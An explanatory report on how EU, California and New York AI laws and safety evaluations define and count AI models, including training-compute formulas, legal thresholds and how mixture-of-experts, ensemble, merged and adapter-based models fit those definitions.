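# Where one AI model ends and another begins: how laws and safety evaluations count AI models

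## What is an AI model, and why do regulators need to count them?

An AI model consists of a large set of numbers that training has adjusted, called parameters or weights, and an architecture, which specifies how to calculate with them. Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators all run on such models. To sell access to a model as a product, a company adds a user interface, standing instructions, safety filters and other software. The result is an AI system, meaning one or more models plus whatever connects them to users or to an environment.

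Laws on advanced AI in the European Union and some US states place duties on model developers, and safety evaluators publish their results model by model. Both require a way to tell one model from another. That is easy when a company trains one network and never changes it, but few current products are built this way. Developers derive models from older models, combine several in one product, switch between them while a user is typing, and replace them without changing the product's name.

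### How developers make a model

Apertus, a family of language models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS, is a convenient example because its developers publish nearly everything about it. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, which comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both use the transformer architecture, as nearly all current language models do. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of blocks (80 in the larger model), and the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Each block has an attention mechanism, which relates a token to the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Apertus is a dense model, meaning that it uses all of its parameters to process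 every token.

Most of the parameters' values come from pre-training. The network predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and after each batch an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. Apertus's pre-training used 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages and up to 4,096 graphics processors. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune the base model by training the same parameters further on a smaller, chosen set of data, often example requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

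Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the second generation went through all of these stages. The team started from the old weights and continued pre-training on text, images and audio, using about 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a last round of training on preferences between answers. The architecture stayed the same, but the vocabulary roughly doubled, from 131,072 entries to 266,440.

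The team published the weights after each major stage as well as at the end. Each fixed version of a model's weights is called a snapshot, and the release lists five for the small model and four for the large one. Users can also set a flag in their request to turn on a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. This mode uses the same weights, but some hosting companies offer it at a separate address. So Apertus 1.5 is two models by the developers' description and nine by the list of published weights, and a hosting company's customer counting addresses could easily arrive at four.

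### How to estimate training compute

Several laws sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. For a dense language model a short formula gives a good approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-writing model, briefly derives the factor 6. When a token passes forward through the network, each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The backward pass, which works out how the parameters should change, requires about twice as many, or four per weight, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs.

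For the larger Apertus model of 2025, the formula gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Hernández-Cano and colleagues' detailed count is 6.74 × 10^24, about 7 percent higher. The formula leaves out, among other things, the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. According to the expression for this work in *CWM*, it adds about 4 percent to the formula's result for a network of Apertus's dimensions on passages of 4,096 tokens, and about 60 percent at 65,536 tokens, the longest input that the first Apertus accepts.

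Because the formula multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, a small model can take more computation to train than a larger one. Two of the unnamed models listed in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) show this. The formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for one with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens.

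The formula needs adjusting outside plain pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers it trains on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore adds up the compute for generating the answers, running a reference model over them, and updating the parameters. The first two steps each take one forward pass, or about 2 operations per parameter and token, and the update takes about 6, for a total of about 10. Whether the four operations outside the update count depends on the law. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions, replace N with the number of active parameters for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token.

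A second method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission applies it to an image generator that took 200,000 processor-hours. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, the result is about 10^23 FLOP.

Outsiders often have to guess some of these inputs. Utilisation in large training runs is typically between 30 and 50 percent, according to *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. A wrong guess within that range can change the result by a factor of 1.7. Even the estimates Epoch AI labels "confident" could be off by a factor of three in either direction. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports and belongs to a category with an uncertainty factor of 31. The Commission expects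 developers to estimate their own compute to within 30 percent, so regulators depend on developers' records when a model is near a legal threshold.

### Models made of models, and models made from models

All of this assumes that N and D belong to one identifiable network. Six common constructions make that assumption doubtful:

- A mixture-of-experts model is a network with many sub-networks, the "experts", of which only a few run for each token.
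- An ensemble is a group of separately usable models whose answers some further step combines, for instance by majority vote.
- A merged model is a single set of weights that someone has made by averaging or otherwise combining the weights of several models.
- A router is a component that decides which of several models will answer a request.
- A distilled variant is a model, usually a smaller one, that learned from the outputs of another model.
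- An agent is a model inside software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, so that it can carry out a task in many steps.

### What depends on the count

The way models are counted most directly affects which legal thresholds for training compute they cross. The European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a language model is a "general-purpose AI model", whose provider must, among other things, provide documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25 FLOP, EU law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft and attack. US state laws on "frontier models" use 10^26 FLOP. The large Apertus model of 2025, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is in the EU's lower class. Suppose a company trained two networks of that size and sold them behind one chat window. They would both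 stay in the lower class if counted as two models, but would move to the higher class if counted as one, because their combined compute would be 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP.

Forecasts of how many models a law will cover also depend on what counts as one model. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. It extrapolated that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. These figures include only notable models that involve a new training run. Including every fine-tuned version would make the count far higher, while counting by product family would make it lower.

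The count also affects who owes the duties. If a company fine-tunes somebody else's model and sells the result, either there is still one model, for which the original developer is responsible, or there are two, and the second company is legally a developer. A related dispute is whether a harm comes from the model or from what a company has built around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes one such criminal case. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The defendants argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the model. The court instead focused on their own actions in changing the system prompts, configuring the safety constraints and designing the interaction. The developers have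 appealed.

The problem also arises in safety testing, because an evaluator tests a particular snapshot, perhaps with particular filters and instructions, and customers may later use a different combination under the same name. For example, anyone who accepts the terms for Apertus 1.5 can download either the final weights or the base weights, which have had no safety training.

Developers' own documents show that the line between model and product has blurred. Sun and colleagues trace what companies call the documents that report their test results. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 in 2020 but a "system card" for GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic made the same change between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. Sun and colleagues interpret the new titles as a response to products that had come to include more than the model itself. Google DeepMind still uses "model card", but its card for Gemini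 3 Pro covers product-level safety filtering. A document with either title can therefore report results for a combination of weights, filters and instructions.

### A test for what belongs to a model

The EU's AI Act defines AI systems and general-purpose AI models but not the plain term "AI model", according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*. Sun and colleagues set out to fill this gap and began by collecting existing definitions. They searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. The search found 896 papers, of which 37 remained after screening. They also went through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand, including Chinese ones.

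Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. These counts are rough because definitions found in both searches count twice, many entries paraphrase one another, and the database search covered only English. Still, the gap is large, and they attribute it to policy's long-standing focus on whole systems.

Many of the definitions also come from a few shared sources, chiefly a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig and a series of documents from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The EU, the standards body ISO and the US standards agency NIST all drew on the OECD's wording. The meaning of "model" changed across these documents. In 2019 the OECD used the word for a representation of a system's surroundings, such as a self-driving car's map of the road. Its 2024 memorandum kept that sense but also described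 a model as a core component that turns inputs into outputs. The newer sense fits a language model much better, since a chatbot's network is not obviously a model *of* anything.

Sun and colleagues extract three criteria from the OECD's 2024 text. A part of a system belongs to the model if the system needs it to produce outputs, training changes its parameters, and those parameters usually stay fixed after release. They condense these criteria into a working definition for present-day neural networks, in which an AI model consists of trained parameters and their architecture. The definition includes the architecture because the parameters are only numbers, and the architecture specifies how to compute with them. An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface to the environment, and the configuration that connects these and any other components.

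The important addition for counting is that several trained parts form one model when they work together to produce a single inference and none of them is usable for that purpose on its own. The table shows how Sun and colleagues classify the parts of a typical language-model product, with filters split into two kinds.

| Part | What it is | Trained parameters? | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
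| Weights | The numbers that training adjusted | Yes | Yes |
| LoRA adapter | A small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message | No | No |
| Retrieval database | Documents from which software fetches passages to add to the input | No | No |
| Temperature | A setting for how much chance enters the choice of each token | No | No |
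| Rule-based filter | Fixed rules that block or alter inputs or outputs | No | No |
| Trained filter | A classifier that has learned to recognise unwanted text | Yes | Unclear |

Most of these classifications are easy to apply, because an engineer can check whether a component contains trained numbers, and they help to describe real disputes. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, partly over the personal data that OpenAI had used for training. Its order applied to the service, but the contested data had already shaped the model's weights. Sun and colleagues treat a complaint about training data as one about the model, and a complaint about documents that the software looks up at run time as one about the system. A US settlement with Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, restricted access to its database of faces but not its recognition algorithm. Classifying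 a dispute this way identifies who would be able to comply with a legal requirement, though, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't settle what the law should require.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters are a harder case than the table suggests. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a large one. A square matrix of Apertus's width, 8,192 by 8,192, has about 67 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 262,144, or 0.4 percent as many. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model because it is useless without the model beneath it, but the model works without the adapter. Under this rule, a company that keeps one base model and twenty adapters, one for each client, could claim to have one model with interchangeable parts, and a critic could just as well count twenty models.

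Sun and colleagues apply the test inconsistently to trained filters. They answer "maybe" in one table and "yes in some cases" in another, but when discussing EU law they class output filters and guardrails as system components without qualification. Their own rule about parts suggests that a trained filter is a second model within the same system, because it takes in a text and returns a verdict, which is a complete inference, and can do this without the language model. On that reading, a chatbot with one trained filter on its inputs and another on its outputs contains three models, although only the language model is likely to be general-purpose in the EU's sense.

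The definitions have no legal force. Sun and colleagues recommend that the European Commission adopt them in a future version of its guidelines, and expect the definitions to remain workable for five to ten years. The test identifies what a model consists of at a given moment, but they do not claim that it settles when a change produces a new model. They think the question of what a model consists of comes first, because nobody can judge how far a modification has altered a model without knowing what the model was. One case they leave undecided is a network whose weights stay the same while someone replaces the simple mathematical function applied between its layers.

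Under this test, the thinking mode of Apertus 1.5 is not a separate model, because the same weights produce the answers whether the flag is on or off. Giving the mode a separate address at a hosting company does not change the count. The five published snapshots of the small model share an architecture but contain different trained parameters, and each runs without the others, so they are not parts of a single model in the way that a base and its adapter are. But the test does not determine whether they are five models or one model at five stages of its training. The same uncertainty arises if a company downloads the last snapshot and trains it further.

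## How do existing laws say what a model is?

Existing laws do not use a test like the one Sun and colleagues propose. The European Union, California and New York each regulate a class of general-purpose models trained with a great deal of computation. Their laws define the limits of that class with some care, but are much less careful about what counts as one model. The EU leaves the word "model" undefined, and California defines it so broadly that it covers a whole product.

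### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 3(63), which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines on those rules, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the model reaches the market, but excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

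These conditions separate general-purpose models from other models, but they don't help to tell one model from two, because they start from the undefined term "an AI model". The nearest thing to a definition is recital 97. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which help courts interpret the articles but create no duties.) According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the Act, AI models are "essential components of AI systems" but become systems only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The recital also says that developers may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but not how much change that takes. The Commission has since suggested a figure of a third of the original training compute for companies that modify someone else's model. It treats a provider's later work on its own model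 as part of the same model's lifecycle.

The July 2025 guidelines do not bind providers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so providers have good reason to follow them.

The European Commission chose an indicative criterion that developers can check more easily than the wording of Article 3(63). A model is probably general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission based the compute threshold on recital 98, which treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. It estimated that training eight models of roughly that size took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission had proposed a different threshold in its public consultation,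 but later dropped several examples below 10^23 FLOP because academic groups and non-profits had trained those models purely for research.

The Commission allows for exceptions because the criterion can wrongly include or exclude a model. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech meets the criterion, since transcripts are text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

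Article 51 creates the higher class, general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model belongs to it if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities when cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider may contest the presumption but must supply evidence against it, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the class. The Commission also expects the level of "the most advanced models" to rise over time, so in principle a model can exceed 10^25 FLOP and still stay out of the class if the best models are far enough ahead.

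Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it. The Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before a large training run starts, because companies allocate computing resources in advance. A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission of a model that does not exist yet.

### Two meanings of "training compute" in the EU

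The thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP apply to different quantities, although the European Commission calls both "training compute". For the 10^23 threshold, it counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative training compute. According to Recital 111, this covers pre-training, fine-tuning, the generation of synthetic data and other work that a developer does before release to make the model more capable.

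Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If the data is not publicly accessible, the cumulative figure includes the compute for generating it, even for outputs that the developer threw away. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. If a developer combines existing weights or starts from them, the compute that trained those weights also counts. The Commission allows providers to leave out the compute for:

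- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- research that improves the model only through what people learned from it, including failed experiments;
- training the parent model in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning;
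- recalculating intermediate results during training to save memory.

The two quantities can differ. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The model then generates 25 trillion tokens of exercises with solutions. At about 2 operations per parameter per token, this step adds 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer keeps the best tenth of this text and trains the model on it, which takes another 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP.

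| Step | Direct compute (FLOP) | Cumulative compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Generating the exercises | 0 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Training on the best tenth | 1.05 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^24 |
| Total | 7.35 × 10^24 | 1.085 × 10^25 |

The 10^25 threshold applies only to the cumulative figure, so the Act would presume that this model has high-impact capabilities. But if the developer put the exercises online for anyone to download, the guidelines, read literally, would let it leave the 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP out of that figure. The model would then be below the threshold, even though its parameters were unchanged. The Commission's reason for the exception is that public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That reason is fair for text collected from the web but poor for text that the developer generated itself.

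In reinforcement learning, the operations that update the parameters count towards both figures. The answers the model generates are synthetic data, so the operations that generate them count only towards the cumulative figure, and only if the answers stay private. The guidelines are less clear about running the reference model, since the Commission excludes compute for *training* auxiliary models but does not mention compute for running them. Its general rule is to count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, so running the reference model probably counts towards the cumulative figure too.

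### Changes and enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but apparently left its definition of a general-purpose model and its compute thresholds unchanged. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026), mainly postpones the rules on high-risk AI systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the changes. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *EU AI Act News* (2026), lists no change to the thresholds and gives 10^23 FLOP as the current figure. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which EduVerse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, still bases Article 51 on high-impact capabilities.

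The official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the date as 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one passage and July 2026 in another. These dates are more likely a mistake than evidence of a revision, since Mayer Brown describes the same threshold as the 2025 text.

One amendment does make the line between model and system more important. The new version of the European Commission's *Article 75* gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, sole supervision of most AI systems whose developer also developed the underlying model. The rule also applies when two companies in the same group developed them. It has exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the administration of justice. If a developer sells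 a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office normally supervises both. If another company builds a chatbot on the same model, national authorities normally supervise the chatbot. If that company modified the model so heavily that it became the provider of a new one, the AI Office would presumably supervise the chatbot instead.

The European Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. They include requesting documents and obtaining access to models for evaluation, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies this transition period to a model's entire lifecycle. Updates by the provider belong to the same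 lifecycle, so an old model that its provider has updated since 2025 seems to keep the later deadline, while a new model with identical capabilities would not get it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the procedure for evaluations. The Commission may demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and may inspect and change the state of the system while interacting with the model. Providers must give access to "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model concerned" that the evaluation requires, but the regulation does not list these elements. The omission may matter little in an investigation, since the Commission can also access much of what surrounds the model.

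The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the companies' safety practices, but not about how the companies count their models.

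Uuk also summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including any about compute.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Unlike the EU, California defines "artificial intelligence model". The definition, in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code (reproduced by Counsel Stack), covers "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This is close to the wording that the OECD and the EU use for an AI *system*. Under a literal reading, a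 chatbot together with its interface, filters and search tool is a "model" in California.

Other parts of the section suggest a narrower meaning of "model". A "model weight" is a numerical parameter in a frontier model that training adjusts. "Deploy" includes giving third parties a model for "combination with other software", which would be an odd phrase if the other software were already part of the model. The law also excludes harm that a frontier model causes together with other software, unless the model materially contributed to it. These provisions make the most sense if a model is roughly the trained parameters and their architecture, which is how Sun and colleagues understand it, but someone could still use the broad definition to argue otherwise.

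California law defines the models it regulates in two steps. A "foundation model" is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes operations from "the original training run" and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

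This rule is much simpler than the EU's. Whether a foundation model is in the class depends only on the amount of compute used to train it, so a weak model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is included while a more capable one trained with 9 × 10^25 is not. The definition has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model, or of the provider's right to contest a presumption.

The law places its duties on a "frontier developer", meaning someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. So a company can become a frontier developer when it starts training, before it releases the model. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have further duties.

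The requirement that one person used the computing power leaves a gap. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and an unrelated company continues the training with another 3 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. If the first company's training run counts, the result is a frontier model, but neither company has used more than 10^26 operations, so on a literal reading the model has no frontier developer. If the run does not count, the result is not a frontier model. A regulator might argue that this defeats the law's purpose, but little in the definition of "frontier developer" supports that argument.

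California's definition also has no list of exclusions like the Commission's, which leaves out operations repeated to save memory. Training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and calculates them again later. If it repeats the whole forward pass, each parameter takes about 8 operations per token instead of 6, so a training run that takes 8 × 10^25 operations by the usual formula takes about 1.07 × 10^26. California's definition refers to the computing power used in training and does not exempt the repeated operations, so whether a developer has a frontier model could depend on how it managed memory. California also explicitly counts integer operations, while the EU's thresholds refer only to floating-point operations.

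### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has already had two definitions of a frontier model, although it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original covered any AI model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute to train, as well as models made from a frontier model by distillation. The amended act drops the cost test and the distillation clause, and adopts California's definition almost word for word.

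Dropping the cost test matters because computing gets cheaper. One of the Commission's examples uses a processor with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50 percent utilisation, it performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 56 million processor-hours. If an hour costs less than about $1.80, the whole run costs less than $100 million. Falling prices would therefore have put more and more models above 10^26 operations outside the original act, whereas under the amended act they only make it easier for new developers to reach the threshold.

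Because later training also counts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could take a model over the threshold even if pre-training did not, as Cooley points out. For example, 9.5 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 6 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning add up to 1.01 × 10^26. Cooley also advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

New York and California require a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use, and Wiley notes that a model card or system card with this information is sufficient. Total compute cannot determine whether a modification is substantial, so developers have to judge this separately.

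The amended act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state that do academic research. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and has broad authority to make rules under it. California's act gives its agency no comparable authority, so New York can more easily clarify doubtful cases without new legislation. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, but both laws remain in force unless Congress or a court acts.

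### Earlier American definitions

The figure of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order defined an AI model as a component of an information system, a narrower definition than California's. Its central term, "dual-use foundation model", meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing serious risks to security or public health. Its interim reporting threshold was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

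California's legislature passed a more detailed scheme in 2024, in a bill called SB 1047. Its basic unit was the "covered model", which took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Fine-tuning a covered model produced another covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. The bill also had a separate term, "covered model derivative", for four kinds of descendants:

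- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with post-training modifications other than fine-tuning;
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations;
- a copy combined with other software.

The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their covered models, and derivatives of those models, from creating unreasonable risks of critical harm. A copy was therefore covered even if it did not count as a new model, and the original developer kept some responsibility for it. Derivatives included models combined with other software, so the bill also covered agents.

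The fine-tuning threshold was a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, whereas the EU's is a third of the original model's training compute. For a covered model trained with just over 10^26 operations, the fixed threshold is about 30 percent of the original compute, close to the EU's third. For one trained with 10^27, it is only 3 percent. As models grew, a proportionally smaller modification would therefore have been enough to create a new covered model and transfer the main responsibility to the company that made the modification.

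Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his objections was that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the category of derivatives.

### The texts side by side

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Unit regulated | Threshold | What compute counts | Who is responsible |
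|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower class | In force; enforcement since August 2026 | General-purpose AI model | 10^23 FLOP and output of language, images or video (indicative only) | Compute that directly contributes to parameter updates | Provider that places the model on the market |
| EU AI Act, higher class | In force; enforcement since August 2026 | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable), or Commission decision | Cumulative compute, including some synthetic data generation | Provider that places the model on the market |
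| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Person who trains the model and uses that much compute |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Nearly the same wording as California | Person who trains the model |
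| New York RAISE Act, original | Amended in March 2026 | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distillation from a frontier model | Operations used in training | Developer that spent over $5 million on one frontier model and over $100 million in total |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Covered model and its derivatives | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million; for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 and $10 million | Original training and fine-tuning, each with its own line | Developer of the covered model |
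| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Dual-use foundation model | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Operations used in training | Company developing the model |

### Which constructions the texts mention

Of these texts, only the European Commission's guidelines and the original RAISE Act name distillation. Only the guidelines name the merging of weights and quantisation (storing a model's parameters with less numerical precision). The California and New York texts use the general phrase "other material modifications". This could cover a merged or quantised model, but it fits a distilled model less well, because a developer can train one from scratch without modifying an earlier model.

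None of the definitions mentions ensembles or routers. They all apply a threshold to "a model" in the singular, without specifying when to add together the training compute of several networks. If a company sells two networks trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each as one product, California's broad definition of a model as a "system" gives a regulator some basis for adding the two figures, which would put the product above the state's threshold. That argument is harder to make under EU law, which treats models and systems separately.

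The European Commission counts one kind of inference compute, the operations that generate private synthetic data for training. None of the thresholds includes the operations a model uses to answer customers after release, so a developer can let a model reason ten times as long on every question without increasing the total counted toward them.

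## Is a mixture-of-experts, an ensemble or a merged model one model or several?

A mixture-of-experts model combines its parts inside the network as it processes each token, an ensemble combines finished answers, and merging combines weights before the resulting model is used. Sun and colleagues' test is whether the trained parts can produce an answer alone. By that test, a mixture-of-experts is one model, an ensemble is several, and a merged model is one new model made from older ones. Their training compute, which can determine whether a legal threshold applies, is harder to establish.

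### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller feed-forward networks, the experts, take the place of the usual single one in each block, along with a small router. (This router works inside the network, unlike the routers that switch between whole models.) For each token, the block usually works as follows:

1. The router calculates a score for every expert from the numbers that currently represent the token.
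2. It selects the few experts with the highest scores.
3. Those experts process the token, while the others do nothing.
4. The block adds up the selected experts' outputs, weighted by their scores, and passes the result to the next block, where another router makes a new selection.

If a network has 60 blocks that each select experts for every token, a 500-token answer involves 30,000 separate selections, so no single expert processes a whole question on its own.

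Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, has eight experts per block and uses two of them for each token, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). It has 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for any one token. The other 34 billion belong to the six experts left idle in each block, so each expert has about 5.7 billion parameters across all blocks, and the parts that every token uses have about 1.7 billion. The computer must hold all 47 billion parameters in memory but does only about as much arithmetic as it would for a dense model with 13 billion.

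An expert takes in and puts out intermediate numbers. It can't process a question or produce an answer, so Sun and colleagues count all the experts and the routing mechanism as a single model. This holds even if the routing has no trained parameters. In the first few blocks of DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese open-weight model family from 2026, a fixed function of the token's identity selects the experts, and that function is still part of the architecture.

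### Active or total parameters?

The usual formula for training compute, 6 × N × D, gives very different results depending on whether N is the number of active parameters or the total. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, gives the figures for two open-weight models, Pro and Flash, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives them for a third. The table applies the formula to the pre-training of all three.

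| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP by active parameters | FLOP by total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Arcee Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^25 |

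All three models are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP if their training compute is calculated from active parameters, but above it if calculated from total parameters. Using total parameters also puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro above the threshold of 10^26 operations in the California and New York laws.

The European Commission's general method for estimating compute is to multiply the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass. An idle expert performs no operations, so only the active parameters count. Epoch AI estimates compute in the same way, as does *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. California and New York count the operations used in training, which leads to the same answer. The Commission's guidelines also give a formula that uses the total number of parameters,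 but only for "some dense" language models. Applying it to DeepSeek-V4-Flash would overstate the compute by a factor of 22.

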